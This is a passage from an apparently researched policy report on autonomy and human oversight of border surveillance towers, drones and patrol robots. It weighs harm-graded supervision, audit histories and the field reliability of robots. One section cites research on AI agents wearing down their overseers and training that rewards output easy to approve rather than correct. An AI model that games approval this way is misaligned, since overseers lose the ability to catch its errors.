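| Aggressive, siren and lights | 29.2 |
| Passive, siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 |
| Aggressive, siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 |

The most effective robot reduced the number of victims by 46.6% compared with no robot, and this difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. Across all the robot conditions, the average number of victims was 25.5% lower than with no robot, but this result narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.057). Smoke made the largest difference. Adding it to an aggressive robot with a siren and lights cut the number of victims by 35.6%, whereas adding the siren and lights to a bare robot made no significant difference. With smoke, the aggressive robot did better than the passive one,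 but not significantly.

The simulation favoured the robots. They always had the shooter's location, moved 30% faster than he could walk, and had no sensor errors, mechanical faults or delays. The simulated pupils followed a script, and the researchers didn't measure whether smoke would slow a real evacuation or hinder rescuers. The participants were acting, although an earlier study had found that such role-players resembled real school shooters in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. McClurg and Wagner also describe the no-robot group inconsistently, once as part of this study and once as coming from a previous one. If it came from the previous study, some of the difference between the groups could be due to changes between the studies.

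The study didn't test human supervision. It didn't compare the robot with one steered by a person or with a fixed smoke machine, so it can't show how much the robot's autonomy contributed. At most, it supports letting the robot move and create distractions without further approval once people have established that an attack is under way. The emergency justifies that freedom, but a man walking through the brush at night presents no comparable emergency, so the result doesn't apply to a drone that follows him.

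### Grading the steps by harm

The US government already grades AI uses by harm, though coarsely. A rule from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) classifies a use as "high impact" if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". DHS put 35 of its law enforcement uses in this category for 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

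A scheme for field robots would need more than two levels of oversight. Agencies and makers tend to defend particular levels rather than a complete scale, so the scale in the table is reconstructed from their arguments.

| Step | Worst likely harm | Can it be undone? | Time available | Supervision proponents would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Nobody looks for a person in distress | No, if the person dies | Seconds | Out of the loop, with later checks on what the machine missed |
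| Classify and alert | Agents pursue the wrong person, or the software filters out someone who needs help | Yes, until someone is harmed | Seconds | Out of the loop until the alert, then a human check |
| Launch a drone | Filming of bystanders, or a crash | Footage can be deleted, but an injury can't be reversed | About three to five minutes to get airborne | On the loop, with power to recall |
| Follow | Long surveillance of an innocent person, or a frightened person running into danger | Only partly | Minutes to an hour | On the loop within limits of time and place, and in the loop beyond them |
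| Identify | Officers treat someone as a suspect by mistake | Usually, if someone corrects it before officers act | Usually minutes | In the loop |
| Send officers | An armed confrontation with the wrong person | Yes, until they arrive | Minutes | In the loop |
| Stop, search or detain | Loss of liberty, or a struggle that ends in injury | Release ends it but doesn't erase it | Usually minutes | An officer decides in person |
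| Use force | Death | No | Sometimes seconds, but longer if only a robot is in danger | In the loop for every use |

Time is shortest at the two ends of the chain, when a tower detects movement and when someone considers using force. Proponents would automate only detection, even though speed favors automating both, because a death can't be reversed. They also want detection to be automatic because its worst outcome is a missed person, and making the tower wait for approval would cause it to miss more people.

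Supporters of requiring a human decision before every enforcement act would accept most of this table but disagree about launching and following. They would make a drone wait for approval before it follows anyone, whereas the graded scheme lets it start by itself and continue until it reaches a limit.

That makes the choice of limits important. Under sensible limits, the drone would call its operator after ten minutes, or sooner if the person enters a house or residential street, stops moving, or goes out of sight. If nobody answered, the drone would stop following the person unless they seemed to need rescue.

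But a machine can ask for help only with problems it detects. A drone that loses one walker behind a ridge and starts tracking another may not detect the switch, in which case it would not alert its operator. A timer will reliably end a flight after ten minutes whatever the drone has detected. Limits based on time and place are therefore safer than limits that depend on the drone interpreting its sensor data correctly.

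### An alert can already be serious

In the table, an alert counts as a minor step because a person checks it before officers set off. Critics object that the alert itself may determine whether they go. An agent who has only a small thermal image and the word "person" has little basis for questioning the machine's label, so armed officers will probably go.

More detailed labels would make this worse. A GDIT vice-president told Defense One that the company had found a supplier whose models could recognise "a person with a long rifle" and a person with a backpack full of possible contraband. A camera usually can't show what is inside a backpack, and a long rifle may belong to a rancher. If the rifle label is wrong, or the person has an innocent reason to carry one, officers will approach that person expecting a gunman.

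DHS's classifications have tended to play down this problem. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the department appears to have concluded in many cases that a tool doesn't affect rights if a human reviews its output, even when the tool is part of a process that probably will affect them. The journal's example is a CBP system that tells people, animals and vehicles apart at the border. Just Security also interprets the phrase "a principal basis" as covering any important factor in a decision. On that reading, an alert would count as a principal basis if it was an important factor in an agent's choice to stop someone, even if it wasn't the main factor and a person had glanced at it first.

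Proponents can reply that an alert, like a phone call from the public, supplies information and leaves the decision to the agent. The comparison is fair when the alert only reports movement. But a dispatcher can question a caller and will usually discount a vague report, while a tower provides only its images and label. The benefit of having a person review the alert depends on how many of the machine's errors that person catches.

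The graded scheme can answer much of the objection if agencies grade alerts by the actions they trigger. An alert labeled only "person" could go straight to an operator. A label that suggests a weapon or contraband could stay off the officers' screens until a human had confirmed it from the images, which the officers could also receive. This would take some time, and agencies would need an exception for when an agent was already close to the person, but it would still focus human attention on alerts where a mistake could get someone shot.

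### Permissions tend to widen

Once a machine is allowed to take one step alone, allowing it to take the next looks like a small change. The Border Patrol's strategy for 2024 to 2028, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Border Patrol Wants Advanced AI to Spy on American Cities*, moves within two sentences from detecting and classifying threats to tracking them "in near real-time through an integrated network". The docked drones would add launching and pursuit. McClurg and Wagner, who tested robots with fixed behaviour, suggest that a future robot might switch from passive to aggressive by itself, depending on what the shooter was doing.

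Staffing makes such steps hard to reverse. An agency that no longer needs approval for each flight will probably reassign the staff who gave it. If the drones later turn out to follow the wrong people, the agency would have to ground them while it hired and trained operators to restore approval, so it will be tempted to let them keep flying without it.

Funding also encourages expansion. CBP has certified that GDIT's towers can detect, identify and track objects autonomously, and ExecutiveBiz reports that the certification makes them eligible for funds from the 2025 budget law. Makers therefore have a much stronger reason to show that their towers can act alone than to show that they work well with an operator.

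Proponents answer first with fixed limits that would remain however well the robots performed. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes one for border robots, a ban on using force even under complete human control. It also recommends that CBP add rules for these robots to its use-of-force policy. Such limits work best where the agency can't change them by itself. CBP's refusal to put San Clemente's privacy limits into a contract matters because a contract or a law would bind the agency in a way that a camera setting doesn't.

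Their other answer is to test the machines before each extension. Joshua Powell, CBP's deputy chief AI officer, told HSDF The Podcast that models go through "a significant amount of testing" before they get close to operational use. Testing would act as a restraint only if the agency set the pass mark in advance, published the result, and tested the operator along with the machine. A trial of automatic following, for example, could have drones switch to the wrong person on purpose and measure how many operators noticed, and how quickly. If the trial failed, the old approval rule would stay in force. CBP would first have to decide what counts as good enough, because its tower programme had no approved performance goals when GAO assessed it.

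## The case that an operator is not a sufficient safeguard

Supporters of the first two positions disagree about when an operator should step in, but they all assume that stepping in at the right moment will prevent harm. Supporters of the third position reject that assumption and don't think an operator's approval or monitoring is enough to make a border tower or a police drone acceptable.

Some critics would make an agency prove that a system works before using it, let independent auditors check the proof, and ask the public for consent. Others would ban some uses however good the supervision was. A tower that passed every test and won a public vote would satisfy only the first group.

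### A job people may be unable to do

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes the fullest case for requiring proof that human oversight works. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills, that tell governments how people should oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Another 14 stress that officials are free to depart from the machine's output, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

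An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person whose approval is a formality. The power to override a machine helps only if people use it when the machine is wrong, and Green cites evidence that they often don't. Police in London trusted a live face recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that score a defendant's risk, but they did so in the wrong cases, typically to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended releasing.

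Rules that require meaningful involvement usually require the overseer to understand the machine and weigh its output against all other relevant factors. In the experiments Green cites, explanations of an algorithm's output didn't help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more. Training reduced but didn't eliminate automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its failure to raise an alert, over other evidence.

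Green thinks the difficulty is inherent in the job. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. This applies less to a tower, which an agency buys because human watchers get bored. An operator with a clear picture should be able to tell a cow from a man. But if the software ranked people by how threatening they were, the operator would have little independent basis for correcting the ranking.

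Most of Green's evidence comes from courts, police stations and welfare offices, and it is mixed. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff had overridden many of the tool's errors. He also accepts that better design could improve oversight, for example by making people record their own judgment before they see the machine's, but he argues that agencies should have to show that it does.

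### How a weak check protects the machine

Green's other objection is that human approval can make a doubtful tool look respectable. It applies to *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to show a judge a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to change some, the court still has to ask whether the score is good enough.

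Officials similarly defend border towers by saying that agents make the final decision. But CBP buys towers because they change where agents go and whom they stop, so the quality of the alerts still matters. Having the final say can also make the operator a scapegoat when a decision goes wrong.

If officials trust a machine only because someone will often overrule it, Green says, they should improve it or stop using it. He bases his claim that human oversight legitimises these tools mainly on how courts, agencies and vendors defend them. It is harder to know whether an agency would give up a tool if it could not cite an operator as a safeguard. CBP might well keep using its systems, since it has told contractors that it hopes people will need only to monitor them periodically.

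### Proof before use

Green would replace the general requirement for human oversight with two stages of review. In the first stage, the agency must justify using the algorithm at all and show that any human oversight it proposes works. The justification depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy tests have shown the algorithm to be.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
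|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide without it |

Under this scheme, a tower could turn its camera towards movement on its own once tests had shown it to be reliable, because the task needs almost no discretion. Deciding whether to keep following someone needs much more, so a drone shouldn't do that alone, however reliable it is. This looks much like supervision graded by harm, but Green puts the burden of proof on the agency. Operators should decide without the drone's help until the agency shows that they decide better with it.

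To show this, developers would first run quick, cheap laboratory experiments with members of the public, and then laboratory experiments with the officials who would use the system. The agency would keep monitoring its operators after adopting the system.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar rule since 2018, which requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology, discuss it at a public meeting and get the City Council's approval before using it. For federal agencies, Green suggests the procedure they already follow for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how they addressed those comments in the final rule. CBP would have to follow that procedure before letting docked drones launch on a tower's alert.

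### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

An operator who passed such tests might get worse over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They write about AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running software. Someone who approves one prompt after another stops reading them. People also lose the skill to judge the underlying work if they rarely do it themselves, and are then least prepared when the program fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this second problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

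Mitchell and colleagues add that the machine could get worse too. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions to them. If a tired overseer approves output quickly and the developer counts the approval as a success, training will favour output that is easy to approve over output that is right.

The paper contains no evidence from robots, and only part of its argument carries over. Its claims about fatigue and lost skill draw on decades of research into automation, including aviation, so they plausibly apply to someone watching border towers. A border agent who hasn't searched raw video for a year may be slow to take over when the software fails. But AI agents are hard to oversee largely because they produce so much text and take so many steps the overseer can't see. A drone operator has a video and a map, and usually has minutes rather than seconds to decide.

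Operators' mistakes could affect the software's training only if a robot's maker used their responses to teach it, as GDIT hopes to do for recognising weapons. If operators confirmed doubtful reports of rifles in blurred images, the software could learn to make more of them.

Mitchell and her co-authors still see a role for overseers, and recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without the machine and planted errors to see whether the overseer notices. They would also keep the job away from anyone who benefits from an approval. These measures could supply some of the evidence Green asks for, although Mitchell and her co-authors warn that monitoring overseers is itself a form of workplace surveillance.

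### What auditors found on the border

The US government's earlier border systems show, over many years, what happens when an agency buys technology before measuring how well it works. The first was the Integrated Surveillance Intelligence System (ISIS), which the immigration service deployed in 1997. It combined buried sensors, cameras on poles and a database of alerts. According to GAO's *Border Security* (2006), it covered about 4% of the northern and southern borders in August 2005.

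The Integrated Surveillance Intelligence System (ISIS) had people at every step. Its sensors couldn't distinguish people from animals or bad weather. When one went off, an assistant in a control room had to choose a camera, point it at the spot and work out what had happened, then radio an agent to investigate. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005) describes one site where a single assistant handled the radio, the sensor alerts and 32 cameras, with only three keyboards to steer them.

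The inspectors examined all 32,741 records from five 24-hour periods in the spring of 2005. Sensors had triggered 31,787 of them. More than 90% of the responses to sensor alerts were to false alarms. This is the share of alerts that were false, which differs from the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that set off an alert. Reports from residents, agents and other agencies led to an arrest at least as often as camera sightings did.

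These figures are rough, because agents sometimes arrived too late to see what had triggered a sensor and sectors labelled the same result differently. Officials also objected that arrests are a poor measure, because they depend on how many agents are free and because a camera that deters people leads to fewer arrests. But by then the government had spent more than $429 million on the programme. Officials had repeatedly told Congress that it was a "force-multiplier" that let each agent do more, but they had no figures to support the claim.

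ISIS is good evidence for Green's view that agencies need more than operators. Its sensors sent thousands of alerts a day, and an agent who went to investigate one could often see that it was false. But none of the officials the inspectors interviewed in the sectors said they were analysing the alerts' accuracy. The operators handled cases one at a time, and only an outside auditor added them up.

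DHS announced a successor, America's Shield, in 2004. GAO found that by August 2005 the programme had filled 30 of its 47 office posts and defined the duties of three. The department's investment review board declined to approve the programme's plans, and DHS stopped work on it. This is the closest example in this history of the kind of check Green wants, because the board acted before the department had built the system.

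DHS then turned to SBInet. Between March 2008 and July 2009, testers found about 1,300 defects, and GAO reported that new defects were generally appearing faster than the contractor fixed them. The programme office had also complained to the contractor that changes to the test procedures seemed designed to pass the system rather than find out whether it worked. If a contractor can rewrite the tests for its own system, an agency's report that the system has passed means little, which is the best reason to add independent auditors to Green's scheme.

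The Secretary of Homeland Security ordered a review of SBInet in January 2010 and froze part of its funding in March, as GAO (2010) told Congress. In May, GAO urged the department to reconsider the investment (*Secure Border Initiative*, 2010). The department cancelled the programme in January 2011.

EFF reports the same problems in the programmes that followed. In 2017, GAO found that Border Patrol stations in the Rio Grande Valley had credited one type of tower with helping in about 500 cases over six months, although Texas had no towers of that type. The DHS inspector general later concluded that CBP still lacked the data and the standard process needed to judge whether its technology worked.

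EFF sees a cycle in which officials rename a failed programme and start again. The auditors' findings support much of that account. However, GAO and the inspector general can recommend changes but can't stop a purchase, so their audits may record a failure without preventing it.

### Harm to people who never set off an alert

Suppose every alert from a tower was correct and a careful operator checked each one. People planning to cross would learn where the tower was and walk around the area it covered. Their new route might be longer and steeper, and they might need more water than they could carry. Some would die without setting off an alert, so the operator would have had nothing to approve or refuse.

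Border Patrol officials accept the first part of this account. In 2005 one told the DHS Office of Inspector General that people who learn where the cameras are may choose not to cross there, and officials counted this as a benefit. According to EFF, RAND's 2020 study found strong evidence that one type of fixed tower had reduced arrests. One official said this was because migrants had begun to "walk around the viewshed", the area visible from a tower. The dispute is over where those people go next and how many die.

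In *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary "Funnel Effect" on the U.S.-Mexico Border* (2021), Chambers, Boyce and colleagues tested the idea in one busy corridor between Sonora and Arizona. They modelled how much energy a person would use to cross the terrain, then compared the results with changes in border infrastructure and records of where people had died. They found a significant correlation between the location of surveillance technology, the routes migrants took and the places where searchers recovered human remains.

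Samuel Chambers, the lead author, said in Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier* that more bodies were turning up in remote areas outside the towers' range. He concluded that there was no humanitarian way to watch the border.

His study is the most direct evidence that surveillance moves people into deadlier country, but a correlation in one corridor can't show how many deaths the towers caused, because agents, fences and smugglers also influence where people walk. *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* (2024) used hot-spot analysis, which maps where deaths cluster, and found a substantial increase in southern Arizona after the Secure Fence Act of 2006, a law best known for walls. The paper also describes how extra funding in the 1990s paid for agents, lighting, sensors, cameras and fencing together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any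 one of them.

The death counts are also unreliable. The Binational Migration Institute (2024) says that the true number is unknown but well above the official one, and that nobody tracks deaths independently along the whole border. The records will understate the danger of detours if searchers are less likely to find bodies in remote places, but they may exaggerate the change if volunteers have started searching those places more.

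Humanitarian groups counted 225 bodies near the Arizona border in 2021, the most since they began in the 1990s, but a rise in deaths may partly reflect a rise in crossings. Jones's comparison of deaths with entries, in *Prevention-by-Deterrence Policies Have Counterintuitive Relationship to Migrant Death Crisis*, is more telling. Deaths in the Border Patrol's Tucson sector stayed high even as fewer people entered, which he attributes to changes in how people crossed. This evidence makes it likely that border enforcement as a whole has pushed people into deadlier terrain. It is much less clear how much the towers have added, and none of these studies isolates the effect of autonomous towers.

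The argument applies equally to a camera that a person steers, so it is an objection to surveillance rather than to autonomy. It also fits fixed towers better than docked drones, whose coverage is harder to predict and walk around. But it shows why checking alerts can't be enough, because the person who could prevent this harm is the planner who decides where a tower goes, perhaps after using a model like Chambers's to estimate where people would walk instead.

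### Uses that supervision would not make acceptable

Someone who wants proof before use could accept a tower if the agency showed that it wouldn't lead to deaths, but those who want bans think some uses are wrong even when the machine and its operator perform well. Paige Corich-Kleim of No More Deaths, a humanitarian group, told Context that "smart" technology has the same effect as a wall. EFF has urged San Clemente to reject CBP's tower outright, and the Federation of American Scientists memo's ban on force by border robots rests on the same view.

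Green partly agrees with this group. He would have an agency check for "red lines", uses that are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, before it applies his tests. His example is police face recognition in Detroit, where officers wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match. The police chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department used it almost entirely on Black suspects. Green argues that only a ban would remedy this, and that better oversight could make matters worse because an unjust tool that made fewer mistakes would be harder to oppose.

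Molnar (2026), in *Ghost Sharks, Robo-Dogs, and the Theater of Border Technologies*, is wary of regulating one machine at a time. Search and rescue groups she works with in Arizona and Texas say the robot dogs that DHS publicised don't seem to be in wide use. She thinks such publicity presents migrants as a security threat and distracts from systems that get less attention, such as fingerprint and face registers and software that sorts visa applications. Rules that cover only the conspicuous machines would leave these other systems in place.

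She doesn't ask for a ban on robot dogs, and her reasoning implies that banning them alone would achieve little. Her argument is more useful for deciding what a review should cover than for deciding which machines to prohibit. For instance, a review of a docked drone would have to include the tower that launches it and any database that receives its video.

Narrow bans are the easiest to defend. An agency can ban robots from using force and still use them to search for people. A ban on towers would also end whatever rescues they make possible, so its supporters need to show that the towers do more harm than good.

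### The agencies' reply

CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, calls the new system a "smart wall" that makes the most of the agency's agents, according to Reason. The inspector general's criticism of ISIS is the best evidence that newer towers differ from the old ones. ISIS cameras couldn't detect anything by themselves or turn towards a sensor that had gone off, and its sensors couldn't tell a person from an animal. Autonomous towers are designed to do all of this, so it would be unfair to assume that they produce as many false alarms as buried sensors did in 2005.

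Better design addresses only some of the auditors' complaints, though. Scott's claim about agents resembles the "force-multiplier" claim that officials couldn't support two decades ago, and better software won't give CBP a reliable way to measure results. Dave Maass of EFF told Reason that studies have never shown that the towers work. The four vendors that passed CBP's autonomy test may have answered part of this criticism, but an outside auditor would need the test procedures and results to judge how much.

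The agencies' second reply is that people would also die without surveillance. John Mennell, a spokesman for the Border Patrol in Arizona, told Context that smugglers leave people in the mountains, and that surveillance helps agents find those in trouble. He said agents answered more than a dozen calls for help a day. Corich-Kleim replied that migrants turned to smugglers because enforcement had made the journey harder.

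Both could be right about different people. A tower may help to save someone who collapses within its range and endanger someone who walks around it, although people have also died near towers. Counts of rescues and bodies are therefore not enough to show whether the towers save lives overall. That would also require estimates of how many people die on the detours and how many would have died unseen without the towers.

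Public consent has a similar gap. Leaders of the Tohono O'odham, a Native American people whose reservation spans the border, reluctantly accepted new towers because armed smugglers were crossing their land and people had broken into homes. Residents could weigh their safety against their privacy in a vote or public meeting. Migrants who might die on a detour around the towers would have no vote, so a review that relied on local consent would still need someone to consider the risk to them.

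## How reliably robots move, communicate and keep working outdoors

To supervise a robot, an operator must know where it is and be able to send it orders. Outdoors, a robot can get stuck in mud, run out of charge, lose track of its position or lose its radio link. The operator then has to recover it, replace it or do without it, and if the link has failed, the operator may be unable to do anything.

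Towers avoid most of these problems because they don't move, though they still need power and a data link. Much of the evidence on mobile ground robots comes from American cities, which have hired patrol robots for smooth floors and pavements, and from Ukraine's army, which sends ground robots across a muddy front line tens of thousands of times a month.

### Crossing rough ground

Wheels are simple and use little energy, but the Knightscope K5 that New York's police tried in the Times Square subway station couldn't use stairs, according to Gothamist's *There's a new sheriff in Times Square … and it's an NYPD robot* (2023). Wheeled robots can have trouble on paved ground too. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* reports that a Knightscope robot fell into a fountain in Washington, D.C., in 2017. In 2016 another rolled over a toddler's foot at a shopping centre in Silicon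 Valley. The company said the robot had veered to avoid the boy, who ran backwards into it. Two accidents aren't enough to estimate an accident rate, but the collision with the boy shows why someone nearby should be able to stop a patrol robot by hand.

Tracks spread a robot's weight over soft ground, but mud can still stop the robot. A Ukrainian commander told Euromaidan Press that the country's heavy black soil clogs ground robots after rain and leaves some stranded. Even short trips can take hours. He said the army was using about 150 models, many unsuitable for the front, and that real missions involve longer routes and less predictable terrain than tests do.

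A legged robot can step over obstacles that would stop a wheeled one, but its software has to choose where to put each foot, detect slips through sensors in the joints and shift the robot's weight before it falls. Developers often train this software in simulation, where a virtual robot can fall thousands of times without breaking. In 2022 DHS tested Ghost Robotics' four-legged machines on asphalt, grass and hills, then on simulated sentry duty in the desert near El Paso, according to News 9's *US Tests 'Robot Dogs' To Patrol Southern Border* (2022). Such a trial can show that a robot can cross this kind of ground, but it would take months of patrols to learn how often it falls or breaks down.

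When a robot gets stuck, the operator can try to steer it out by remote control. This is harder than driving a car because flat video gives little sense of depth. If the attempt fails, someone has to go and fetch the robot. According to War on the Rocks, a fleet of ground robots needs spare parts, repair teams and a way to recover vehicles. A border agency that bought such robots to save staff would have to count the agents needed to recover them.

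### Weather and batteries

Water can short-circuit electronics, and dust wears down joints and covers lenses. Rain and fog blur camera images and scatter the laser pulses that many robots use to measure distance. Drones are also affected by ice on the propellers and by wind, which drains the battery as the motors work to hold position. A drone can measure a strong gust and turn back, but its software may not detect a dirty lens, so the operator has to notice the worsening picture and end the flight. The weather that grounds a drone can also endanger someone on foot, so a rescue service can't rely on drones alone.

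Batteries limit how long mobile robots can operate. According to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, one Ukrainian unit used a single Termit, a tracked cargo robot, for 18 trips in a month and kept it moving for 88.5 hours in total. That averages about five hours a trip and three hours a day, which is heavy use for a ground robot, but a fixed tower can monitor an area day and night.

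A drone also has to save enough charge to get home. Suppose it can fly for 40 minutes and needs 10 to reach the place where a tower detected someone. If it keeps 10 minutes for the return, it can follow that person for 20 minutes at most, and for less if the person is walking away from the dock. To follow someone for an hour, the agency would need several drones in turn. At each handover, the new drone could start following the wrong person, so an operator should compare the two drones' pictures before the first one leaves.

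### Finding the way without satellites

Most outdoor robots work out their position from satellite signals. A receiver measures how long the signals take to arrive from at least four satellites and uses those times to calculate its position, usually to within a few metres under open sky. Canyon walls can block the signals, buildings can reflect them, and jammers can overpower them. A transmitter that imitates the signals can also make the receiver calculate a false position, which is called spoofing.

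Without satellite positioning, a robot can estimate how far it has moved by using wheel rotation, motion sensors or changes in its camera images. Small errors add up. An error of 1% of the distance travelled would reach 200 metres after 20 kilometres. The robot can correct this drift by comparing its surroundings with a stored map, if it has one and the landscape hasn't changed much since the map was made.

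Soldiers from Ukraine's Lava regiment say they used a map of this kind on a combat mission. They scanned the route with a laser, built a three-dimensional model of it and sent out a ground robot, which covered nearly 20 kilometres without operator intervention, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). Cameras and other sensors helped the robot navigate and detect obstacles. This is the unit's own account of one trip along a route it had prepared. The method might suit a patrol that repeats the same fence road every night, but a robot that follows a person will mostly cross ground that nobody has scanned.

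A robot that loses track of its position can send officers to the wrong place or cross a geographical limit without detecting the error. If a drone must stop at the edge of a residential street, its software needs the positions of both the drone and the street. An agency that sets such a limit should have the drone stop following its target when the drone's position becomes uncertain, unless an operator can locate it from the video and take over the steering.

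### When the radio link drops

The operator's commands and the robot's video both travel by radio. Hills and buildings can block the signal, and other transmitters can interfere with it. Engineers can route it around obstacles through a relay in the air, a mobile phone network or a satellite service, but each has gaps in coverage. The link may also slow down before it fails. If the video arrives two seconds late from a drone flying at 15 metres a second, the operator sees the view from 30 metres back.

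In the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, a former member of a military bomb-disposal team says the team regularly lost contact with its robot when buildings or ditches came between them, and that this was the most common reason its missions failed. The team leader then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand. We can't tell from one team's experience how often newer robots lose contact, and some of them have better radios and relays. But canyons and dry riverbeds along the border could block a signal in the same way.

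A robot that has lost contact can't receive new instructions, so someone must decide beforehand what it will do.

| Preset response | What the robot does | What can go wrong | Where it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A ground robot halts, and a drone hovers or lands | It blocks a path, or its battery dies somewhere hard to reach | A ground robot with staff nearby |
| Return | It retraces its route or flies back to its dock | It leaves a person who needs help, or can't find the way without a position | A drone that is following a suspect |
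| Continue | It carries on with its last task | Nobody can correct a mistake or call it off | A fixed patrol on closed ground, or a search for someone in danger |

If the drone's preset response is to continue, the agency has authorised it to follow people without human supervision, even if the agency's written policy requires it at all times.

If a robot loses its link to the operator before the operator approves a step, the software should treat the silence as a refusal. If the link drops after approval, the approval may soon be out of date, so it should expire after a set time without contact.

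Designers also have to decide how long the robot waits before it treats the link as lost. Radio links often drop out briefly, and a drone that turned back after every one-second gap would rarely finish a flight. Waiting 30 seconds avoids most of these unnecessary returns, and a person walking covers only about 40 metres in that time. The drone could climb during the wait, since height often restores a clear line to the antenna, and then fly home if the link was still down.

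For a drone following a suspect, returning is the best default when it loses its link, because the agency risks only a missed arrest. The choice is harder when the drone has found someone lying still. If it stays, it can mark the place for searchers, but they may not learn where the drone is until the link recovers. If it leaves, it can save the coordinates and send them as soon as it regains contact. The better choice depends on how far away the searchers are, so the operator should be able to set the response during the flight, before the link fails.

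Armies often have good reason to choose differently. The Lava regiment's soldiers want their robots to keep working when communications fail, because a robot that stops under fire may lose its cargo or the wounded soldier it is carrying. A border agency that buys a machine designed for war should check how it responds to a lost link before using it near the public. If CBP tests lost links in its drone demonstrations, it should insist that the maker switch the radio off.

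### Deliberate interference

People can cause many of these failures on purpose by jamming or imitating a robot's signals, breaking into its software, or pushing it over. RBC-Ukraine's *Роботи вже воюють в Україні* lists interference with control signals among the risks that soldiers and engineers see in humanoid robots at the front. In New York, a police officer accompanied the subway robot partly to protect it from vandals, according to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*.

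Encryption can stop outsiders from giving a robot orders, but it can't stop them from jamming the signal. Jamming triggers the robot's preset response to lost contact, so smugglers might use it to send a drone home. This is a drawback of making return the default, but letting every drone that loses contact keep following people would be worse. If several robots in the same area lose contact at once, operators should suspect interference and send people to look.

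### Thousands of missions and no failure rate

Ukraine has used ground robots on a larger scale than any police force. Its army recorded 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026). The monthly total reached 31,398 in October, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

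These figures show that ground robots can do useful work in terrible conditions, but not how often they fail. The army logs each successful mission, but failed trips don't appear in the total. Units earn points for each success and can spend them on equipment, so they have a reason to report every one.

A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one through an operator's mistake and the other to an attack drone. This loss rate of about 3% comes from one unit and counts only robots that never came back. It would not include a robot that got stuck and had to be towed home, even though its mission had failed.

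Most robot missions are simple supply runs. According to another Small Wars Journal article, robots handle roughly 80% of front-line logistics, but UA.News reports that they carry out at most 0.3% of medical evacuations. Possible reasons for the difference include the number of suitable machines and the risk of losing a wounded soldier, who can't be replaced like a load of water. Soldiers who evacuate the wounded by robot told Small Wars Journal that they also need artillery, drones and distractions to protect the trip.

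Border work would be easier in some respects than supply work in Ukraine, because the robots would not face shelling. But a supply robot travels to a known destination and does not have to follow people who are trying to get away from it. Ukraine's experience is therefore much stronger evidence for using ground robots to carry water or equipment to a known place than for letting them follow people unsupervised.

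### Patrol robots in American cities

An investigation by the non-profit outlet Proof News, published by 404 Media, found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. Most of the cancelled contracts were with Knightscope. Some trials were only meant to last a few months, and others ended for reasons unrelated to how well the robot worked, so the count isn't a failure rate. New York's police returned a leased Boston Dynamics robot dog in 2021 after a public outcry, and Salem, Oregon, ended a three-month trial of three robots in a garage for lack of money. Complaints about the Salem garage had fallen sharply, but the police couldn't tell whether the robots or new traffic-calming measures were responsible.

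New York's subway trial provides little evidence of how the K5 would perform by itself. According to Audacy's *NYPD robot ends patrol of Times Square subway station*, the robot patrolled from midnight to six in the morning under a seven-month contract, always with a police escort. A security officer quoted by Popular Science said he rarely saw it away from its charger and that the police would "never let it" do anything. The city didn't keep it in the station after the trial. A robot that needs an officer beside it saves no labour, but the police may have escorted the K5 more out of caution than because of its limits.

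Dublin, Ohio, agreed to pay just over $128,000 for two Knightscope robots but deployed only one, which it first stationed in a parking garage in July 2025. The city expects about $60,000 back for the other, according to WHIO's *Ohio city discontinues police robot program after failing to meet operational needs*. The police retired the deployed robot after almost ten months. It had not identified a single crime or contributed to any tickets or arrests, according to a city spokesperson in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (Vugrincic, 2026). The robot may have missed crimes, discouraged them or patrolled a place that had few. The city could have learned more by comparing the garage with a similar one that had no robot, or by staging incidents to see whether the robot raised an alert.

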